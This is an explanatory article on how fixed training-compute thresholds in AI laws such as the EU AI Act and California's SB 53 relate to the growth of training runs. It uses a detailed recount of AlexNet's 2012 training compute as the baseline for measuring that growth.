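# How quickly do fixed compute thresholds in AI law become obsolete? AlexNet's 2012 training run as a baseline

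## What is a compute threshold, and which laws use one?

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence model above which a legal duty or presumption applies to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and California sets one at 10^26. A company whose training run exceeds a threshold must, depending on the place, notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents.

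Legislators wanted a simple way to identify the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, but a number fixed in a statute doesn't move with the frontier. This mismatch matters more now that regulators can impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The oldest of these thresholds dates from October 2023, so there are only three years of experience to judge by. The history of large training runs is longer, and AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is a convenient starting point.

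### Operations and operations per second

Most of the numbers inside an AI model are floating-point numbers, which are stored in a form of scientific notation, as digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) used a slightly wider definition, "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the same words from the AI Act. Read literally, an "assignment" would include storing a value, but people who estimate training compute normally count only the arithmetic.

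FLOP is a quantity, like kilometres driven. Operations per second, written FLOP/s, is a speed. To get from the speed of a chip to a quantity of computation, one multiplies by the running time and the number of chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. In one week at that speed a single A100 performs

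312 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 604,800 s ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

A developer would therefore need about 1,000 of these chips for a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and about 10,000 to reach 10^26. Real training runs need more, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other.

Writers on policy often confuse FLOP, a count of operations, with FLOP/s, a rate, partly because "FLOPS" can stand for either. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a detailed analysis of the EU's political agreement of December 2023, gives the threshold in FLOP/s in one sentence and in FLOP in the next. The difference matters in law because Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of each kind, 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

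Training compute is the total number of operations that a developer uses to train a model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, by exposing it to data. For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with one billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes out at about 10^23 FLOP. The laws differ somewhat over which stages of training count toward the total.

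### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Regulators would presumably prefer to measure a model's ability directly, but nobody can test a model that does not yet exist, and lawmakers wanted some duties to apply before release. Developers do know roughly how much training compute they will use, because they have to reserve thousands of chips in advance. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a Q&A from the European Commission, gives the same reason. The AI Act therefore requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross. California's definition applies even earlier, because a company counts as a "frontier developer" once it has started a training run that it intends to take past the state's threshold.

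Outsiders can also check the compute figure afterwards. Heim and Koessler note that a company renting out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. Testing a model's abilities usually requires access to the model.

These two conveniences matter only because training compute is related to what a model can do. Across many training runs, researchers have found that a model's loss (a measure of its errors in prediction) falls in a fairly regular way as training compute rises. These patterns are called scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks, and better performance tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse a capable model for more purposes and will also rely on it more heavily. Each of these relationships is approximate, and Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, still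 call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". A recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly describes training computation as "one of the relevant approximations".

Benchmark scores and model size also have flaws as regulatory measures. A developer might adjust a model to fall just short on a particular benchmark while keeping it nearly as useful, whereas cutting compute with a given training method produces a weaker model. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. Training compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data in a single number. A law that relied on model size would need a second figure for data, since a small model trained on a lot of data can outperform a larger one trained on little.

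Training compute also rises with cost, so a law can use a threshold to avoid regulating universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. They assume an NVIDIA H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they exclude staff and all computing other than the main run. The Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of a 10^25 run at tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, most organisations could not afford one in 2024. But the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, according to a finding Heim and Koessler cite. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost under $3 million after a decade.

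In a position paper written during the EU negotiations, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers "unsuitable" and asked lawmakers to confine the rules for general-purpose systems to high-risk applications. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism and argue that a threshold should work only as an initial filter. It should select models for closer examination, and the results of that examination should decide what the developer has to do. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess the risks it poses to society.

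Using a compute threshold as a filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute measures danger badly, because a better measurement follows. It is a weaker answer to Hooker's complaint that thresholds become outdated, because a threshold that has drifted away from the frontier no longer works as a filter.

### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A threshold fails by over-inclusion when it catches many models that are no longer near the frontier. Suppose a country sets a threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a year when two companies train above it. The regulator hires a dozen people, who read both companies' safety files carefully. Five years later, chips are much cheaper and sixty companies exceed the threshold, including a bank with a chatbot for mortgage questions. The same dozen people now have to search sixty files for the two or three that deserve their attention.

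Under-inclusion happens when a threshold misses models as capable as those lawmakers meant to cover. Suppose the same country set its threshold at 10^24 FLOP because models of that size had begun to find serious flaws in hospital software. Three years later, a laboratory with better training methods trains an equally skilled model with only 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This model is as dangerous as the ones that prompted the law, but it falls below the threshold, so the laboratory has no obligations to the regulator.

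To fix these failures, the country would have to raise its threshold to exempt the bank, but lower it to less than a fifth of its present value to cover the laboratory. One threshold can have both problems at once, and then no single number fixes them. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would leave the regulator with fewer filings but miss a whole range of efficient and dangerous models, while 10^23 would require the laboratory to file, along with perhaps several hundred companies of no interest to the regulator. Heim and Koessler therefore say that the right direction of change is "not obvious". Better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that the models just above it do little harm. Society's defences also matter, because a model that could do great damage to unprepared institutions may do little once they have adapted.

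Over-inclusion is a failure only if a law is meant to cover just the most advanced models. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2024 can still do so in 2030, however many better models exist by then, so a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger has good reason to keep it in view. The main laws in force instead target the most advanced models. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The California Department of Technology must advise every year on how to keep the state's legal definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Both laws use a fixed number to track a moving frontier, so the number works only while it still picks out the models at that frontier.

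### The thresholds in law

The United States set the first compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about its plans, how it protected the model's weights (its parameters) from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as those of DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that both thresholds were interim, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce issued a definition. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but several later statutes have used the 10^26 threshold.

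In the EU, a general-purpose model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 51*. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. According to guidance from the European Commission, the duties end when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the argument; if it rejects the argument, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The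 EU can therefore exempt models above the threshold and include models below it, but it must decide each case individually. California's definition allows no such exceptions and covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but left the compute threshold unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July still has 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

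A lower threshold helps to decide which models count as general-purpose. The AI Act gives no compute figure, only a remark in a recital about models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turned that remark into a compute threshold. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must then keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The criterion is only indicative, so a sufficiently versatile model trained with less compute still counts as general-purpose, while one that can only transcribe speech does not, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP.

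Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's consultation draft and final text, records that the draft proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The Commission's list of reference models at the time included several with less than 10^23 FLOP. The Commission decided that these models, which academic groups and non-profits had built purely for research, did not represent those the Act should cover, and it raised the threshold to 10^23. The tenfold increase came from this change in the sample of models, not from any change in the technology during the three months between the opening of the consultation and the final text.

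California's present law was its second attempt. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the dollar figure would have been the stricter condition from the start, and falling prices would have exempted ever larger runs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected, among other things, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised ones proved just as dangerous.

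Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but replaced the test of model cost with one of company revenue. Every developer above the threshold has some duties, but the heavier ones, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer". A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. This spares small companies the heavier duties as training at 10^26 becomes cheap. But a young company with little revenue could train the best model in the world and owe only the lighter duties.

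New York and Illinois followed. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10^26. Illinois appears to use the same figure, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three statutes "substantially harmonized". The heaviest duties in Illinois again start at $500 million of revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). South Korea also set its threshold at 10^26, in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act.

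| Measure | Threshold | Date | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Signed 30 October 2023 | Reports to the federal government on training plans, security and red-team results | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | In force 1 August 2024; duties from 2 August 2025 | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
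| European Commission guidelines | 10^23 FLOP, plus output of language, or of images or video from text | 18 July 2025 | Indication that a model is general-purpose: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | Current; not legally binding |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Passed August 2024 | Safety plan, means of shutting the model down, audits | Vetoed 29 September 2024 |
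| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Signed 29 September 2025 | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework for large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed December 2025 | Safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Probably 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Signed 6 July 2026 | Transparency reports; safety framework and yearly audit for large developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
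| South Korea, AI Basic Act decree | 10^26 FLOP | In force 22 January 2026 | Risk assessment and risk management over the model's life | In force |

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 stood when governments chose them

No government has published a calculation of danger to justify either number. In July 2023 a widely read paper on frontier AI regulation suggested that a law could cover any model trained with more than some amount of computation, and offered 10^26 FLOP as an example. Executive Order 14110 adopted the same figure three months later. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, EU negotiators discussed values from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range, before settling on 10^25 in December 2023, late in the legislative process.

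GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the natural model to compare with both thresholds. OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's threshold was therefore roughly half of GPT-4's training compute, and the American order's general threshold was about five times GPT-4's. The EU meant to regulate models already on sale, while the American threshold was above every model then known and would apply only to the next generation. Heim and Koessler report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, a rate at which it increases fivefold in about fourteen months.

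The EU set its threshold at about half the computation that outsiders believed GPT-4's training had used, which left little margin for error in the estimate. Companies kept such figures private, and after the Commission's press briefing on the agreement, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* called it "completely unclear" for whom the stricter rules were intended.

### AlexNet as a starting point

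AlexNet is a more reliable baseline. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Because the margin was so wide, much of the field took up large neural networks trained on graphics chips, the approach behind every model that the laws above now cover. AlexNet also has a firm date, and its makers published what OpenAI did not publish for GPT-4: the design of the network, the two chips they used and the number of days the training took. Anyone can estimate its training compute from these details. Common estimates are a little under 10^18 FLOP, more than ten million times less than the EU's threshold.

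## How much computation did training AlexNet take?

A single training run of AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Researchers estimate this by counting the arithmetic needed for one photograph and multiplying by the number of photographs the network processed in training. They can check the result against the chips' speed and the number of days training lasted. Published figures range from 2.7 × 10^17 to 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP, mostly because people count different things under the same name. The entry that won the 2012 contest combined seven networks, and training all of them took many times more computation.

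### The design of the network

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with about 60 million parameters in eight layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. The first layer receives a photograph as three grids of pixel values, one each for red, green and blue. The last layer produces a score for each of 1,000 categories.

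The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and computes one sum at each position. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and moving four pixels at a time. Because a kernel applies the same weights at every position, a convolutional layer does a lot of arithmetic with few parameters. The last three layers are fully connected, so every output has its own weight for every input. These layers hold most of the parameters but use each one only once per image.

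The network was too big for the memory of a single graphics card, an NVIDIA GTX 580 with 3 gigabytes, so Krizhevsky and his colleagues put half of the kernels on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Kernels in the second, fourth and fifth layers use only the half of the previous layer's output that is on the same card. This halves the arithmetic in those three layers, a reduction that some later estimates don't account for.

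### Counting the operations

Computation in a layer can be counted in multiply-adds, each consisting of one multiplication and one addition. The total for a layer is the number of outputs times the number of weights that feed each output. In the first layer, each of the 96 kernels is applied at 55 × 55 positions, which produces 290,400 outputs. Each output needs 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiply-adds, so the layer needs about 105 million. The same calculation works for the other seven layers.

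| Layer | Outputs | Weights per output | Multiply-adds (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 | 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 | 105.4 |
| 2, convolutional | 27 × 27 × 256 = 186,624 | 5 × 5 × 48 = 1,200 | 223.9 |
| 3, convolutional | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 | 149.5 |
| 4, convolutional | 13 × 13 × 384 = 64,896 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 112.1 |
| 5, convolutional | 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 | 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 | 74.8 |
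| 6, fully connected | 4,096 | 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 | 37.7 |
| 7, fully connected | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 |
| 8, fully connected | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 |
| Total | | | 724.4 |

Pooling after the first, second and fifth layers keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grids from 55 positions to 27, 13 and finally 6. The count leaves out pooling and other minor steps, which take a few operations per output, compared with hundreds or thousands for the main sums.

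Two surveys of neural networks, *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) and *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), give the same total of 724 million. In the original paper, Krizhevsky and his colleagues give the input width as 224 pixels, but an 11-pixel kernel moving four pixels at a time does not fit evenly into that width. It fits evenly, in 55 positions, into the 227 pixels that *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* uses. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also give the first layer 253,440 outputs, and using that number would lower the total by less than 2%.

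At two operations per multiply-add, the forward pass, in which the network turns a photograph into scores, takes 1.45 billion FLOP per photograph. Training adds a backward pass, which works back from the error in the scores to find how each weight should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* estimates that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Each layer has to compute how the error depends on both its weights and its inputs, and each calculation is about as large as the forward pass through that layer. Training on one photograph therefore takes three times the forward pass, or 4.35 billion FLOP.

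Krizhevsky and colleagues trained the network for roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs. It needed so many passes partly because of dropout, a technique that switches off a random half of the outputs in two of the fully connected layers so that the network does not simply memorise its examples. They report that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps. The whole calculation is

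724.4 × 10^6 multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 photographs × 90 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

A more careful count changes the result only slightly. The first layer can skip half of its backward pass because no layer comes before it, and this lowers the total by 5%. Using the more precise figure of 1.28 million training photographs, as some later researchers do, raises it by 7%. Updating the weights adds less than 0.1%, because the network did this only once for every 128 photographs.

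The rule of thumb for language models, 6 × parameters × tokens, underestimates AlexNet's training computation. With photographs in place of tokens, it gives 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, about a twelfth of the actual count. The rule only holds when each parameter is used in one multiply-add per example, but AlexNet's first layer uses each weight 3,025 times per photograph.

### Checking against the hardware

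The other method needs no knowledge of the network's design. Krizhevsky and his colleagues report that training took between five and six days on two GTX 580 cards. Each card has a top speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, and 5.5 days is 475,200 seconds, so the two cards could have performed at most

2 × 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 475,200 s ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

Real training runs don't reach their hardware's top speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed they achieve. If AlexNet's training took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, its utilisation was 31%, with a range from 29% if training lasted six days to 34% if it lasted five.

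That figure is believable. Epoch AI observed utilisation between 30% and 75% in its own experiments with convolutional networks on single graphics cards, and AlexNet's two cards also had to wait for each other. However, nobody appears to have published a measurement of the 2012 run's utilisation. The agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since any count between about 4.5 × 10^17 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP would have fallen within Epoch AI's range. The hardware method is more useful for setting an upper limit. Six days at full speed come to 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, so any higher figure for a single network must be wrong.

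### Why published figures differ

OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet in *AI and compute* (2018), an analysis of the growth of training runs. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. The hardware method, with an assumed utilisation of 33%, gave 5.0 × 10^17. OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three, and for many other systems it had to rely on hardware time alone. Epoch AI suggests assuming 40% utilisation for networks other than large language models, which would raise the hardware estimate for AlexNet to 6.0 × 10^17.

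Some researchers count a multiply-add as one operation because many chips carry it out as a single instruction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet as the baseline to study how training methods had improved. It gives 0.77 billion operations per photograph, and its total for AlexNet corresponds to 2.66 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting each multiply-add as two operations doubles this total to 5.3 × 10^17, close to the other estimates. The paper's table labels the totals as teraflop/s-days (a day's work at a trillion operations per second), but that unit would make AlexNet's total 86 times larger, far more than the two cards could have done.

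The same ambiguity could matter to a company near a legal threshold. A developer that counted each multiply-add as one operation would report a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 6 × 10^24 and conclude that it fell below the EU's threshold. The AI Act's definition refers to any mathematical operation, which suggests that a multiplication and an addition count separately.

An older figure of about 4 billion FLOP for AlexNet's forward pass seems to come from a misread example on the PyPI page for *calflops*, a free program that counts the operations in a neural network. The example gives 4.29 billion FLOP for AlexNet, while a table further down the page gives 1.43 billion, exactly a third as much. The example almost certainly includes the backward pass. Treating 4.29 billion as the forward pass alone and tripling it to add the backward pass gives 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP for the whole run. To do that much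 in five and a half days, the two cards would have had to run at 93% of their top speed, and Epoch AI considers anything above 75% very unlikely even on a single card.

The 1.43 billion in the table is the calflops figure for the version of AlexNet in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *alexnet*, this version follows a later paper, not the 2012 design. It needs about 1% fewer operations, so estimates based on it give 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP instead of 4.7 × 10^17.

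Leaving out the split between the two cards makes a bigger difference. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, puts the forward pass at about a billion multiply-adds and the training run at 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP. Its version of the network fits on one card, so every kernel reads the whole previous layer. The arithmetic is correct for that network, but the one Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained needed less computation per image. The higher figure would still have been feasible on their hardware, at 43% utilisation.

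The estimates of AlexNet's training compute range from about 4.5 × 10^17 to 5.3 × 10^17 FLOP when all are calculated using the 2012 design and counting each multiply-add as two operations.

### One network or seven

The 15.3% error rate that won the contest came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. On the contest's measure, which allows five guesses per photograph, Krizhevsky and colleagues report an error rate of 18.2% for one network of the design described above, and 16.4% when they averaged the predictions of five such networks. The other two networks had an extra convolutional layer and were first trained on a much larger collection of 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories.

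A single network would still have won easily, since the next-best entry had an error rate of 26.2%. But 18.2% is the error rate to pair with 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP when using AlexNet to measure what a given amount of training compute could achieve in 2012. Part of that accuracy came from extra computation after training, because the network classified ten versions of each test photograph (five crops and their mirror images) and averaged the results. On the 2010 contest data, this lowered the error rate from 18.3% to 17.0%.

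Training the five ordinary networks took about 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The other two are harder to estimate because the team did not report how many times the networks went through the 15 million photographs. One pass takes about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP, not counting the extra layer and additional categories. Ten passes would have taken the two cards about a week per network, which seems manageable, and would bring the total for all seven networks to 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Ninety passes, as in the main run, would have taken about ten weeks per network and would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Both totals exclude the final round of training on the contest's photographs.

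The team also trained networks that it did not enter in the contest. It reports how the error rate changed when it used half as many kernels on a single card, left out a normalisation step, changed the pooling or stopped varying the colours of the training photographs. It also found that removing any one of the five convolutional layers made the results worse. Based on these comparisons, the team seems to have trained at least nine additional networks. If each took as much computation as the main run, nine networks would add 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP in total.

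There were probably other training runs. On the conference's website, the abstract of Krizhevsky and colleagues' paper gives an error rate of 18.9% on the 2010 data and describes a network with 500,000 neurons (individual outputs). The abstract in the paper gives 17.0% and 650,000 neurons, so the website probably describes an earlier, smaller version.

Nobody has published a full list of the experiments, but the hardware again sets a rough limit on their total computation. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two cards at his parents' house and kept adjusting its settings during 2012. Two cards running nonstop for a year could have completed about 66 runs of five and a half days each, or about 3 × 10^19 FLOP at the same utilisation. A year of experiments could not have used more than that unless he had access to more cards.

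| What is counted | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of one network |
|---|---|---|
| One network, final run | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 |
| Five networks of the same design | 2.3 × 10^18 | 5 |
| All seven networks in the contest entry | 3.7 × 10^18 to 1.4 × 10^19, depending on the passes through the larger collection | 8 to 30 |
| Two cards running for a whole year | 3 × 10^19 | 66 |

A threshold of 10^18 FLOP would have covered the contest entry as a whole but none of the five ordinary networks individually. Legislators would have had to decide whether the model was one network or the combination that produced the winning predictions, and whether abandoned experiments counted toward its training. Modern laws raise similar questions about what to include.

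Researchers who track training compute have mostly chosen the narrowest definition. OpenAI's *AI and compute* leaves out ensembles, which are combinations of networks like this one. Epoch AI counts the training of a system's final version, and Hernandez and Brown also measure the final run rather than all the compute used in development. The right figure to compare with their estimates for later models is therefore 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report, counting each multiply-add as one operation instead of two shifts a model by six months on the trend. Counting all seven networks instead of one shifts AlexNet by one and a half to two and a half years.

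## How much larger have training runs become since 2012?

The largest training runs of 2026 take about two billion times as much computation as AlexNet's did. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’Ai?* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used almost 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. AlexNet's training took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, so the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 21 million times as large, California's threshold of 10^26 is about 210 million times as large, and 10^27 is about 2.1 billion times as large.

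From the contest in September 2012 to the end of 2026 is 14.25 years, so reaching 10^27 FLOP by then implies average growth of

(10^27 ÷ 4.7 × 10^17)^(1/14.25) ≈ 4.5 times a year,

or a doubling every five and a half months. An error in the baseline hardly matters over such a long period. If the AlexNet figure were wrong by a factor of two, the growth rate would still be between 4.3 and 4.7.

### The largest runs from AlexNet to GPT-6 Astra

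The table uses OpenAI's *AI and compute* for 2014 to 2017 and figures from Epoch AI for most later models. Most of the models set or came close to the record for training compute when they appeared. Llama 3.1 did neither, but Meta published enough about it to allow a good estimate.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of AlexNet | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image classifier | Sept 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1 | Published design |
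| VGG, image classifier | Sept 2014 | 8.5 × 10^18 | 18 | Published design |
| Google's neural translation system | Sept 2016 | 6.9 × 10^21 | 15,000 | Published hardware and time, plus a guess about data |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go program | Oct 2017 | At least 1.4 × 10^23 | Over 300,000 | OpenAI's estimate |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 640,000 | Published model size and data |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 45 million | Inferred from hardware and training time |
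| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Dec 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 110 million | Inferred from hardware and benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 81 million | Published model size and data |
| Grok-3 | Feb 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 980 million | Inferred from company statements about hardware and time |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Almost 10^27 | About 2 billion | Epoch AI's estimate |

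Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens) gives its training compute. For many other recent models, outsiders have to estimate compute indirectly. When they know roughly which chips a company used and for how long, they can apply the hardware method described above for AlexNet. When they don't, Epoch AI compares a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

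The estimates for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, show how uncertain these figures can be. Epoch AI first estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the model's benchmark scores. Later that year, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put the cost of GPT-4.5's main training stage at around $200 million and that of Grok 4 at around $500 million. If a dollar bought as much computation in both runs, scaling down from Grok 4's compute gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, roughly three times the earlier estimate.

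The older figures also have weaknesses. Google published the hardware and training time for a research version of its translation system, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times more data. OpenAI accounted for this by multiplying the research version's compute by about 32.

### How researchers measured the growth rate

OpenAI made the first well-known measurement in 2018 by fitting a line to about 15 prominent systems that had used a lot of computation for their time. Training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than elevenfold a year, and AlphaGo Zero had used over 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. Under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, the increase would have been sevenfold.

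The compute used in the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI published that rate. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3 took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which appeared 31 months earlier. At the 3.4-month rate, compute would have grown 550-fold in that time. Had the rate continued until September 2026, the largest run would have taken more than 10^32 FLOP, over 100,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

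One reason for the break is that AlphaGo Zero was unusual. It learned by playing against itself, and most of its computation went into simulating games to produce training data. Another reason is that researchers in 2012 used far less hardware than they could have. Most of the systems in OpenAI's sample from 2012 to 2014 ran on one to eight graphics chips, and most from the next two years ran on 10 to 100. Epoch AI suggests that growth slowed once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters, though it is not confident in this explanation.

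Sevilla and his colleagues collected 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022, most chosen because they were highly cited, historically important, widely used or the best at some task. Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months. After 2010, it doubled every 5.7 months for most systems, or 4.3-fold growth a year. In a separate group of 16 very large models, beginning with AlphaGo in 2015, compute started about a hundred times higher but doubled only every 9.9 months.

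On this reading, OpenAI found a steep slope because its trend line began among ordinary models and ended among very large ones, while Lyzhov found almost no growth because he compared only very large models. The explanation is plausible, but the division into two groups rests partly on judgement. Sevilla and his colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off to match, and they say they are not confident in the distinction.

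AlexNet is a somewhat high baseline by their data. It used roughly five times as much computation as a typical milestone system of 2012, which their fitted line puts at about 10^17 FLOP. They date the start of the fast growth to about 2010, because other researchers had already trained networks of similar depth, and trained networks on graphics chips, before AlexNet. Starting in 2012 instead hardly changes their result.

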